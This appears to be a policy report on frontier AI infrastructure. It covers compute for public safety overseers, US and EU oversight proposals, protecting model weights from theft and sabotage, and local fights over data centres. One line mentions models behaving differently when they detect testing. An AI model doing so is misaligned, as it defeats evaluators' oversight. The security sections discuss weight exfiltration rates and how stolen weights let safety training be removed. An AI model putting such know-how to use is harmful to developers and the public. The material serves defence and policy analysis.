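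The Department of Energy has much bigger machines. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, has about 37,600 AMD accelerators, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. El Capitan in California is equivalent to about 44,000, but it exists mainly for nuclear-weapons work. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If those chips match the GB200, Solstice would be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, a quarter of what Abilene has now and about ten times the EU's Lot 1 minimum for one gigafactory in Phase 1.

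So the US government has many chips, but safety researchers may not be able to use them. Scientists working on fusion, materials and the climate already wait in long queues for these systems, and companies will share the use of Solstice because they are helping to pay for it. A few per cent of one such machine's capacity would greatly increase CAISI's computing power, and Congress would not have to pay for new chips.

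### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far relied mostly on the companies to build the missing capacity. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

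It had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

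The accord will probably put more people to work checking models at the companies' expense, but it adds no government staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amazon and Microsoft, which own two of the five largest sites, did not sign.

Audits are somewhat better than a company monitoring itself. An auditor inside the company can use its chips and see its unreleased models, and public funding is a poor way to provide either kind of access. However, the company chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, which governments address by setting accounting standards and supervising audit firms, whereas the accord leaves the companies to write their own standards.

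### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that would replace promises with duties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What else the government could do | Who would probably pay for the tests |
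|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Little, as there are no binding federal safety standards | Developers |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Refuse to approve a model's release | Developers |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and limit how fast capabilities grow | Taxpayers, unless Congress adds a fee |

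The last column is inferred from who would do the work. Under all three, taxpayers would presumably pay for the regulator itself.

SAFE AI would increase public capacity the most. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, which matters if automated AI research is the most dangerous use. CAISI could require "meaningful human oversight" of that research, which would in effect ban companies from fully automating it.

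Placing ten evaluators at each of the six companies in the accord would cost $18 million a year, assuming $300,000 per evaluator. CAISI could not afford that today, but it could with the $28 million the administration has requested, if it cut back on other work. The bigger obstacle is probably finding 60 people who are good enough and would rather inspect a frontier laboratory than work for one.

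SAFE AI would also be slow to take effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would provide more testers sooner if enough independent organisations exist, or if accounting and security firms start doing this work. The July version of FRONTIER required independent assessments only for developers that spend heavily on research, to spare smaller ones the cost (Office of Rep. Obernolte). Independent testers could use the same tools and staff for several clients. But they would depend on the industry for their income, so the regulator would need enough experts of its own to notice a bad audit.

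None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. SAFE AI is a discussion draft that followed an outline published on 19 November in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It is the only one with a formal Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress.

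### Is computing the real shortage?

The argument for giving public overseers computing power starts with the British institute's warning. If a model's abilities depend on how much computing it can use on a problem, testers with too little computing power will keep reporting that models are safer than they are. A criminal group or foreign government could use more and be the first to discover what a model can do. Tests also get longer as agents improve, so computing power that was adequate in 2025 may not be adequate now. Overseers who rely on the developer's machines also can't easily check anything the developer doesn't want checked.

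The other view is that chips are easier to get than access or expertise. A government can rent 1,000 chips within weeks, but that doesn't give it the right to examine a model that a company uses only internally. It also can't quickly hire someone who understands why a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Sixteen chips are enough to run a very large model, but only if the overseer has its weights.

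The second view fits the evidence better for frontier models. The three overseers lack different things, and only CAISI is obviously short of money. Another 10,000 chips would not fix the problems at the AI Office or the British institute. The AI Office has the powers but too few staff to use them on dozens of models. The British institute has staff and computing power, but developers could stop cooperating with it.

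Computing power matters more for groups outside the AI Office. A university group that wants to check a company's safety claims has no legal powers and usually no agreement with the developer, so it can work only with open models and whatever chips it can borrow. A reserved share of the gigafactories' computing power would probably help such groups more than it would help the AI Office.

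## How well will the sites and the models in them be protected?

Leading AI developers can probably protect their models against most criminals, but not against a major state that makes stealing them a priority. The EU's gigafactories will have to meet professional security standards, which suit most commercial work but are not designed to stop that kind of attacker. In the United States, few laws deal specifically with the security of AI models, so protection depends mostly on what developers and their suppliers choose to do.

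### Why a stolen model is a safety problem

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also watch for misuse and close the accounts of people who attempt it. These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model's weights. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that someone who steals the weights can remove the safety training. The thief can also run the model where nobody is monitoring its use.

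According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, a thief who has a model's weights needs only chips and knowledge of its architecture to run it, and the weights may reveal the architecture. Sixteen H100s are enough to run a very large model, while the new US rule on foreign data centres starts to apply at about 760.

The weights are also easy to carry. A trillion of them take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. They can leave through the network too. EuroHPC JU wants a gigafactory to have an outside connection of around 5–10 terabits per second from its first day. At the lower speed, a terabyte (8 terabits) would take:

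8 terabits ÷ 5 terabits per second = 1.6 seconds

A thief could not really use the whole connection, but even at one five-thousandth of its full speed, the copy would take just over two hours.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, of a model among the best of its time leaking irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Mistral blamed an employee of an early-access customer.

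An attacker could also secretly damage a model or its training data. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more tempting as AI takes over AI research, because a country that lost a few weeks or months at that point might never catch up.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. It then defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes the protections of the ones below it.

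| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, weights kept off personal devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
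| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, specially constructed buildings |

The SL5 examples in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describe an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, who may spend years and up to $1 billion on it. One billion dollars is about 3% of Epoch AI's estimate of Stargate Abilene's cost.

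The limit on outgoing data shows how a defence can work even after an attacker has got in. Suppose a protected system writes text for 1,000 users at ten words a second each. At about six bytes a word, it needs to send out only 60 kilobytes a second. If the hardware allows no more than that, copying the weights takes:

1 terabyte ÷ 60 kilobytes per second ≈ 16.7 million seconds, or about 193 days

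With a million users, the limit would have to be 1,000 times higher, and someone could copy the weights out in under five hours. A large site would therefore have to split its machines into many small systems, each with its own limit.

RAND presents the levels as guidance, not as a standard that a site can formally pass. Its experts also disagreed more about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can do, so a claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 would be hard to check.

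### How secure are the developers now?

In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, although some were well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts frontier developers at about SL3. It adds that Anthropic has introduced some measures similar to SL4's, such as limits on outgoing data, but that Anthropic enforces these in the network rather than in hardware.

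Recent failures at Anthropic suggest that even SL3 may be too high an estimate. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. This is much less serious than copying the model's weights. But in March Anthropic had also revealed information about the model by misconfiguring a website system, and had accidentally published source code for its programming tool. A company that makes such ordinary mistakes would probably struggle to defend itself against an intelligence agency.

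These ratings are for developers, and a developer may use several sites with different owners. The ratings do not show how well Abilene or any other individual site is protected.

### Why builders have to decide early

Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that take years to prepare. They belong to a task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The first gigafactories should open around then, so their designers are making the relevant choices now.

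Some of these choices concern the building, such as shielding that stops equipment from leaking readable signals and entrances that let in one person at a time. Adding shielding later could mean emptying a hall of expensive machines. Others concern the chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can protect data while they process it, but Nvidia does not promise that this protection will withstand a physical attack on the hardware. Chip makers need years to add security features, so a consortium that orders chips in 2027 will get whatever features the makers have already designed.

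Vetting staff also takes time. Thiergart and colleagues want people with the most sensitive access to go through interviews and continuing checks, and to work in pairs. They doubt a private employer can vet people well enough without government help.

Europe's hardest choice may be whether to combine its sites for the largest training runs or give those runs the strongest protection. Under the draft, each copy of the most sensitive weights stays in a sealed-off part of one site, and large transfers travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this could make it impossible to spread one training run over several sites, which The Future Society wants the gigafactories to be able to do.

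### What the EU requires

EuroHPC JU asks bidders to comply with NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, which requires important organisations to manage their security risks and report serious incidents quickly. The operator must also have ISO/IEC 27001 certification, or a dated plan for getting it. Certification shows that an organisation has a sound system for managing security risks, but not that it would stop any particular attacker.

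Sites that take on sensitive work, such as defence research, need extra measures. Bidders should be able to offer separate zones with their own encryption keys and monitoring, including some with no outside connection. EuroHPC JU also wants a plan for moving to encryption that future quantum computers could not break, and it forbids subcontracting core technical operations to companies established outside the EU.

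The tender does not cover formally classified data. This avoids the expense of securing every site for military secrets, but it also removes an obvious reason to build anything to that standard. A frontier model may be worth more to a foreign government than many classified documents, even though it is not formally classified.

The scoring gives bidders only a modest reason to go further. Security shares a category with user support and customer screening, and that category is worth 15 of the 100 technical points. Technical points make up 40% of a bid's quality score:

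15 × 0.4 = 6 points out of 100

Physical protection earns some credit elsewhere in the scoring, but financial feasibility alone is worth 40 points. A well-run gigafactory would probably reach about SL2 or SL3 on RAND's security scale, although EuroHPC JU does not use that scale.

### What applies to American sites

No US federal law sets a specific security standard for the weights of frontier models, although stealing trade secrets is a crime and listed companies must tell investors about serious cyberattacks.

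California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but lets them choose the measures. They must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so if a foreign government secretly stole weights and no one was hurt, the state might never find out.

The broadest legal duty may come from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the largest models to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. This covers an American site if the developer offers the model in the EU. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (quoted in METR, 2025). Under the code, a developer must state which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outside criminals and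 insiders, but need not include states.

Companies also make their own promises, though they can rewrite them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including all the large American ones. Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's security levels and recommends about SL4 once AI can do nearly all AI research without people. OpenAI promises extra security for its most dangerous models during development. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* criticises the industry for being vague about what such measures would be and when they would start.

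Government contracts can be stricter. Companies that handle sensitive defence information generally have to follow a detailed federal security standard, which RAND includes in SL3. But the contracts protect only the government's information. A cloud company can keep that information in a separate part of its system, and securing that part does not protect a commercial model stored elsewhere.

### Sites that several companies share

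At a site with divided roles, such as Abilene, the guards who control entry to the building and the engineers who control access to the model weights may work for different companies. The AI Act makes OpenAI responsible for the security of infrastructure it does not own, so OpenAI has to require that security through its contracts.

Models are harder to protect at Colossus 2, because Anthropic runs its models there on machines owned by SpaceXAI, a competitor. Encryption inside the chips can help prevent the owner of the machines from reading a customer's weights, but it is weakest against someone with physical access to the hardware, which the owner has.

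A gigafactory could have even more parties. EuroHPC JU makes all members of a consortium jointly liable to it for performing the contract, which should discourage them from blaming each other. But anchor customers may not belong to the consortium. The operator has to prevent leaks between customers in the shared infrastructure, while each anchor customer protects the data on the machines it runs. If an attacker used a weakness in one party's systems to reach the other's, both would have some reason to deny responsibility. The contracts could reduce this problem by naming one party to lead the response to any breach.

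### Physical attacks

An attacker may want to enter a data centre or just stop it from working. Guards, locked halls and regular searches for hidden devices make entry harder, but they would not stop an army. RAND's list of ways to obtain model weights includes both armed break-ins and military takeovers.

Much of a site's power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, which makes the site easier to shut down. In 2013 attackers with rifles damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San José in California. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. EuroHPC JU expects sites to have backup power for about 48–72 hours and at least three separate fibre routes, which would keep them running through a short blackout or a cut cable. Replacing a large transformer, however, can take a year or more.

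Such an attack could be very expensive, but it would not give anyone the model. Theft and hidden sabotage are more serious for AI safety.

### Should one gigafactory have much stronger security?

The Future Society recommends SL2–3 for most work and SL4–5 for the most sensitive work, with at least one gigafactory reserved for the higher standard. Hardware there would produce cryptographic evidence of which software was running and whether anyone had altered it. CFG, a Brussels think tank, also wants one gigafactory at SL4, which it says leading developers have not yet reached.

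Separating the sites would ease a conflict between security and open access. Start-ups want to log in quickly, install any software they need and connect their products to the internet. At SL5, only tested and approved code may run near the weights, and the network has no outside connection. Most gigafactory customers will probably work with models that anyone can download, so there is no reason to keep those weights secret. Customers' own data still needs protection, but SL2–3 should usually be enough.

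The Future Society adds that a secure site could help Europe get access to American models, because developers and governments increasingly attach security conditions to them. This is plausible, but a secure site would not oblige anyone to share a model. Without American models, the site might have few customers, since Mistral, the one obvious European customer, is building its own data centres.

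A smaller facility might therefore make more sense. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that only run finished models, and concludes that builders could start now with proven technology. The sites would have fixed software and very limited connections, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government could put one beside a gigafactory without imposing the secure site's rules on every start-up.

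The main objection to stronger security is that it takes money and time. If it added 5% to the €4–5 billion minimum for a gigafactory, the extra €200–250 million would be at least as much as the EU has firmly promised any single site. If the work delayed the opening, the consortium would also receive its first public payment later. Thiergart warns that developers' research would slow too much if they divided information as strictly as secret government programmes do, and that few top engineers would move to a remote site.

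The benefit is also uncertain. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only six to seven months in cybersecurity, so a stolen model may soon lose much of its advantage. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can give away a research method in a brief conversation, which a secure building would not prevent. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) warned Congress about a competitor training its own model on a better model's answers, which copies the abilities without the safeguards. The competitor needs only a customer's access to do this.

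Meserole, who heads an industry group funded by the large developers, argues that most of the necessary controls are already standard in cybersecurity. Anthropic's lapses support his argument, since better control of contractors and settings might have prevented them at little cost. But even if applied well, standard controls would not stop a powerful state, and a few months' lead could matter a great deal if the stolen model could automate AI research.

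Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not produce that level of protection. A developer loses money when someone steals its model, but other people bear most of the harm if the thief uses it for an attack. This supports the case for public money or other incentives. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to sites that reach a given level. In Europe, EuroHPC JU could pay a higher price for computing time in a high-security zone, so that a consortium could recover the cost without passing it on to customers who do not need the protection.

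## What can the public find out, and who can say no?

People who live near a large American data centre can usually find out how much power and water it will need, but often only after officials have made the first big decision. They may not learn who will use the data centre until even later. Local governments can refuse a project, and many did in 2026, but a refusal is not always final. In the EU, the rules for choosing gigafactories are public and detailed, but the bids are secret and residents have no part in the selection.

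### Project Blue, from first contact to approval

"Project Blue" was the code name for a data centre campus on 290 acres of county land outside Tucson, Arizona. Pima County officials had been discussing it since at least 2023, when the county's procurement director signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The local news site AZ Luminaria (2025) later obtained the agreement, in which the county promised to hide Amazon's role for five years or until the project was finished, whichever came first. If anyone asked for the records, the county had to give Amazon ten days' notice so that the company could go to court.

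The secrecy also kept information from elected officials. Tucson's mayor, Regina Romero, met the project's leaders in 2023, but told AZ Luminaria (2025) that she had not known it was a data centre or that Amazon would run it. The city's unelected staff sign the NDAs, while the mayor and council do not.

On 17 June 2025, Pima County's Board of Supervisors voted 3–2 to rezone the land and sell it to the developer, Beale Infrastructure. The county's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025) gave the land price and the expected jobs and tax revenue, but did not name the site's operator, a different company that was to be identified later. Rex Scott, the board's chair, later said he did not regret his vote, but that "all five of us wish we had more information".

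About five weeks after the vote, residents learned that Amazon was the planned user from a one-page county document that AZ Luminaria obtained through a records request. The county administrator said her staff should have blacked out the name.

| Date | Step | What residents could newly learn | What they could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | County signs the NDA | Nothing | Nothing, since they did not know of the project |
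| 17 June 2025 | County approves rezoning and land sale | Developer, land price, job and tax estimates | Whether the city would annex the land and supply water |
| July 2025 | Press names Amazon, city publishes a draft agreement | Planned user, estimated power and water needs | The same |
| August 2025 | City council refuses to annex the land | | The power supply |
| 25 August 2025 | Utility files its power agreement | 286 megawatts by 2028 | Whether state regulators would approve it |
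| 3 December 2025 | State regulators approve it, 4–1 | Amazon's withdrawal, reported around then | The developer's promises to the county |
| 16 December 2025 | County approves those promises, 3–2 | The final commitments | Very little |

The council refused unanimously, and for a few weeks the project seemed to be over. But Beale had wanted to join the city mainly for its water, so it switched to closed-loop air cooling and stayed under county jurisdiction. The sale contract had required annexation, but Beale said that this condition protected the buyer and that the buyer had waived it, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Supervisor Matt Heinz, who supported the project, told Axios that by then only criminal or fraudulent conduct could justify stopping the sale.

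The opposition changed the project. The city had expected two Project Blue sites to use about 1,910 acre-feet of reclaimed water a year at full size. The wells that now serve the campus have permits for 96 acre-feet, or about 31 million gallons, according to *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026). That is 5% of the earlier figure, though for one site instead of two. Beale originally planned to start operating in 2027 and now says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028.

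Amazon withdrew after the switch to air cooling, and in December 2025 Beale had no user to announce. If the county had named Amazon before the June vote, the information would have been out of date within six months. A rule requiring officials to name the user before they vote is therefore useful but incomplete unless the developer must also announce any later change.

### What the county expected to gain

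Supporters had a substantial economic case. City of Tucson's *Project Blue* cites a study by a consultant that the local chamber of commerce hired with the city and county. The study estimated that the first phase would bring $3.6 billion of investment, 3,000 construction jobs, 180 permanent jobs and $250 million in tax revenue over ten years. The county sold the land at its appraised value of $20.8 million, so the price itself was not a subsidy.

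The guarantees were smaller than the estimates. The sale agreement required only 75 full-time employees, although the county could fine the developer for missing that target or buy back the land if the developer did not meet its obligations. Tucson's $97 million share of the tax revenue depended largely on the city annexing the land. By refusing, the city probably gave up most of that money without stopping construction.

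The figures for tax revenue also give an incomplete picture of the subsidy. In 2025, Arizona exempted equipment at qualifying data centres from its 5.6% state sales tax. If the first phase qualified:

5.6% of $2.4 billion of equipment ≈ $134 million

The state expected to collect $93 million from the project over ten years. A resident who read only the county's announcement would have seen the expected revenue but not the tax the state might give up.

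### A refusal that ended in court

OpenAI and Oracle are building a 1.4-gigawatt Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan. The local board initially voted 4–1 in 2025 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for it. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land.

The township, which has 2,277 people, settled. Planet Detroit reported that the settlement let the project go ahead in return for $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for a community fund. These payments total 0.2% of the project's announced cost of $7 billion. Oracle and OpenAI's involvement was officially announced about a week after a judge approved the settlement, according to Gander Newsroom (2025).

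Residents then tried to influence the power contracts. The utility, DTE, asked Michigan's regulator for quick approval without a contested case, in which opponents can examine evidence and question witnesses. The regulator received more than 5,000 comments, and over 800 people attended an online hearing (Mathews (2025), *MPSC Approves DTE’s Application To Service Saline Data Center*). The state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objected that neither her office nor the public could see the "heavily redacted contract" (Planet Detroit (2025)).

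The regulator approved the contracts on 18 December 2025. Its chair told Planet Detroit (2025) that the commission had reviewed all the hidden passages and made sure that other customers would not pay. That may well be true, but those customers can't read the passages to check.

The courts have given residents little help. A judge refused to let a neighbour of the site intervene in the settlement, although she alleged that the township had never voted on it in public (Planet Detroit). In August 2026, the board that had once rejected the project approved a property-tax reduction for it. A resident has asked the State Tax Commission to step in (Michigan Advance, *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break*, 2026). By November, even an Oracle executive said that the industry had introduced the project badly (Blitchok, *Oracle exec says tech industry mishandled Saline Township data center rollout*,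 2026).

### Why officials agree to keep secrets

Tucson's officials gave several reasons for signing NDAs. A company looking for a site does not want to alert competitors, worry its employees or raise hopes in a town it may not choose. If a local government refuses to sign, the company may cross it off the list, and the officials never find out what they lost. Developers also want to protect their tenants' names, financing terms and engineering designs, according to Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*

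These are good reasons for secrecy while a company is comparing possible sites. They are much weaker when a board is about to vote on one site, because the company has already made its choice and competitors can learn most of what they would want to know from the public rezoning application. Secrecy is still justified for detailed engineering designs, which could help someone attack the site.

Non-disclosure agreements are widespread in data centre negotiations. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) describes state and local officials in Louisiana who negotiated under such agreements, to the surprise of people living nearby.

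### How much has the opposition stopped?

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, publishes a count of projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Relae publishes a count of projects that stopped after community opposition.

| Quarter of 2026 | Counted by | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
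| Second | Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Relae, stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The first figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and the second from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The third-quarter count is much narrower than the other two, which may explain why the numbers appear to fall through the year. By Relae's own measure, cancellations more than doubled from seven in the third quarter of 2025.

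Local governments stopped 11 of Relae's 16 projects, seven by formal denial and four through zoning bans. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reported that the developers withdrew the other five. None of these counts measures how much less computing power the country will have, because developers can move to another county and a blocked project may later go ahead. Project Blue would have looked blocked in August 2025, but a year later workers had cleared the land and drilled wells.

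The sums are large even for this industry, although they cover several years of spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $210 billion worldwide in the third quarter alone. Opposition has made building slower and riskier in some places but has not stopped the boom.

#### Moratoria

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for sites that can use 50 megawatts or more. The law firm Linklaters says developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid. During the pause, the state will prepare a general environmental study and consistent standards for companies, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

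Many local governments now act before anyone has proposed a site. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several examples:

- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on 16 June, after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring town in Minnesota.
- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new construction for 18 months on 30 June.
- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause on 3 August without having received a proposal.
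- Independence County, Arkansas, stopped data centres through 2031 on 10 August, because of its limited water supply.

In Texas, Republican Governor Greg Abbott has also acted, ordering a statewide pause in grid connections and an audit of data centre projects. In Michigan, advocacy groups expect the incoming governor, Jocelyn Benson, to impose a statewide moratorium, according to Blitchok.

### What voters said in November

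On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They chose to limit development in 40 of them, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). Voters had decided six measures earlier in the year, all against data centres, and three more were due in December.

Of the year's 50 measures, 24 were bans or moratoria, ten were non-binding advisory votes, nine concerned a specific project, and seven would change the rules for approving or zoning projects. Ohio had 21 of the November measures. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

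A result of 40 out of 41 overstates how united the country is, because residents put most of these measures on the ballot by collecting signatures, which they are most likely to do where opposition is already strong. No state held a statewide vote. In Ohio, campaigners for a constitutional ban on sites above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July.

But polls also find majorities against data centres. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives the national figure in its title. Trapnell reports an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction. The two questions differ, since someone may want a pause to get better rules and then accept a data centre nearby.

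It is harder to tell whether data centres decided any important race. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, made them central to his campaign and defeated Ohio's Republican senator, Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". In Texas, James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race, had called for an end to the state's sales-tax exemption. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had urged Abbott to impose a moratorium (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

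These candidates also campaigned on many other issues, in a year when Democrats did well nationally. Data Center Watch had found little evidence in September that a position on data centres consistently decides elections. The November results show that candidates who oppose data centres can win, even in Texas, but they don't show that this opposition was why they won.

### What the new disclosure rules cover

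Project Blue led Pima County to change its rules in September 2025. The county must now name the company before any vote, and Heinz said it had to do so 90 days ahead. An NDA lasts 180 days, and the supervisors can extend it to at most two years.

The new rules did not cover existing agreements. In September 2026, *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) reported that county staff had signed an NDA in early 2025 for a second data centre, near Sahuarita. Supervisors who had not known about the NDA found that it stopped them from discussing the project. Later that month, the board voted 4–1 to widen its policy and ask companies to revise old agreements to match (AZ Luminaria). The county cannot easily force companies to agree, but it can still refuse to approve their projects.

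The county also gives a deeper review to projects that expect to use at least about 7.5 million gallons of water a month or that need a high-voltage substation built or upgraded. Project Blue's redesigned campus would probably not have met the water criterion, because its wells can pump only about a third of that amount, but it would almost certainly have met the substation criterion.

State lawmakers have concentrated on electricity and water. A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to give their utility information about their backup generators and to say whether they have also requested power elsewhere in the state. Knowing about other requests helps grid planners remove duplicates from their forecasts, but the law does not give residents a public record. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required data centres to report their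 water use.

According to Data Center Watch, some states have also restricted NDAs, which can make it easier to find out who is behind a project. But a company's name does not show what it will use the site for. Amazon could use a site to host shopping websites, train its own models or rent chips to Anthropic. None of the rules described here requires an operator to publish what kind of AI its customers train or run. The risk frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53 do not have to mention any particular site.

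### Europe's energy reports

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres in every member state to report each year if they have at least 500 kilowatts of IT power. Even the smallest completed gigafactory will need to support 240 times that much. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

A 2024 European Commission regulation requires data centre operators to report to a European database. For each site, they must give the owner, location and installed power, how much energy and water it uses, how much of that energy is renewable, and how much waste heat it passes on to others.

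The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The 2024 regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep the figures for individual data centres confidential. This is in tension with the directive, which requires operators to publish the information except where the law protects trade secrets. In effect, the regulation treats every site's figures as sensitive, with no check on whether they are.

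Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists, reported that Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope had asked for such a clause while the Commission was drafting the regulation, and that the final text closely followed their wording. Critics say the clause conflicts with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information. The close wording is good evidence that Microsoft and DigitalEurope influenced the text, but the Commission might have withheld the figures anyway, because governments also treat some data about important infrastructure as sensitive.

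Companies argue that competitors could use figures for individual sites to work out a company's costs and capacity. This is plausible for electricity consumption, which shows how busy a site is, but less convincing for installed power, which outsiders can estimate from satellite images.

Under the current rule, a resident near a gigafactory may not be able to look up its annual water use in the European database. National law or a local permit could still require the operator to publish it. The database would not show who rents the chips, because operators do not have to report that.

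### What the gigafactory selection discloses

EuroHPC JU has published much more about how it will choose gigafactories than American companies publish about how they choose sites. Anyone can read the minimum sizes, the maximum public payments and the points for each criterion, so a resident of Oulu or Sines can know before the decision that financial feasibility counts for far more than security.

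The same resident cannot read the bid for a local site or even see an official list of bidders. Bids contain prices and suppliers' terms, and there is good reason to keep those parts secret during a competition. There is less reason to hide a site's location, power demand or expected water use, and several groups have announced their sites anyway.

EU procurement rules require EuroHPC JU to publish the winners' names and the contract values after the decision. They do not require it to publish the winners' business plans or their contracts with anchor customers. Anyone living in the EU can request documents under EU access law, but EuroHPC JU can refuse if releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests, unless the public interest in release is stronger. The person can then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

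The European Parliament has had only a small formal role in the programme. National ministers adopted the gigafactory regulation in the Council, under treaty rules that require them to consult Parliament but not to follow its opinion. Parliament cannot choose a site or reject a consortium.

Parliament has more power over the money. Phase 2 depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which needs Parliament's consent. Parliament also decides each year whether to approve how EuroHPC JU has managed its budget. Members who want more disclosure could make it a condition of their support for Phase 2, but by then EuroHPC JU will have chosen the sites.

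### The two systems compared

| Question | Large US sites | EU gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The company chooses the site, local boards decide on land use, and state regulators often review power contracts | EuroHPC JU chooses the winners, and national or local authorities issue permits |
| What is published? | Zoning papers, permits and partly redacted power contracts, often without the user's name | Tender rules and criteria, then winners and contract values, but not the bids |
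| Who can appeal? | Developers can sue over a refusal, residents can sue or, in some places, petition for a vote | Losing bidders can go to the EU's General Court, residents can challenge permits under national law |
| Who audits? | No single public body | EuroHPC JU has the installation audited, and the European Court of Auditors can check EuroHPC JU's spending |
| Who answers if the site fails or is misused? | The developer under its land and power contracts, and the AI developer under any AI law that applies | The consortium to EuroHPC JU, and the AI developer under the AI Act |

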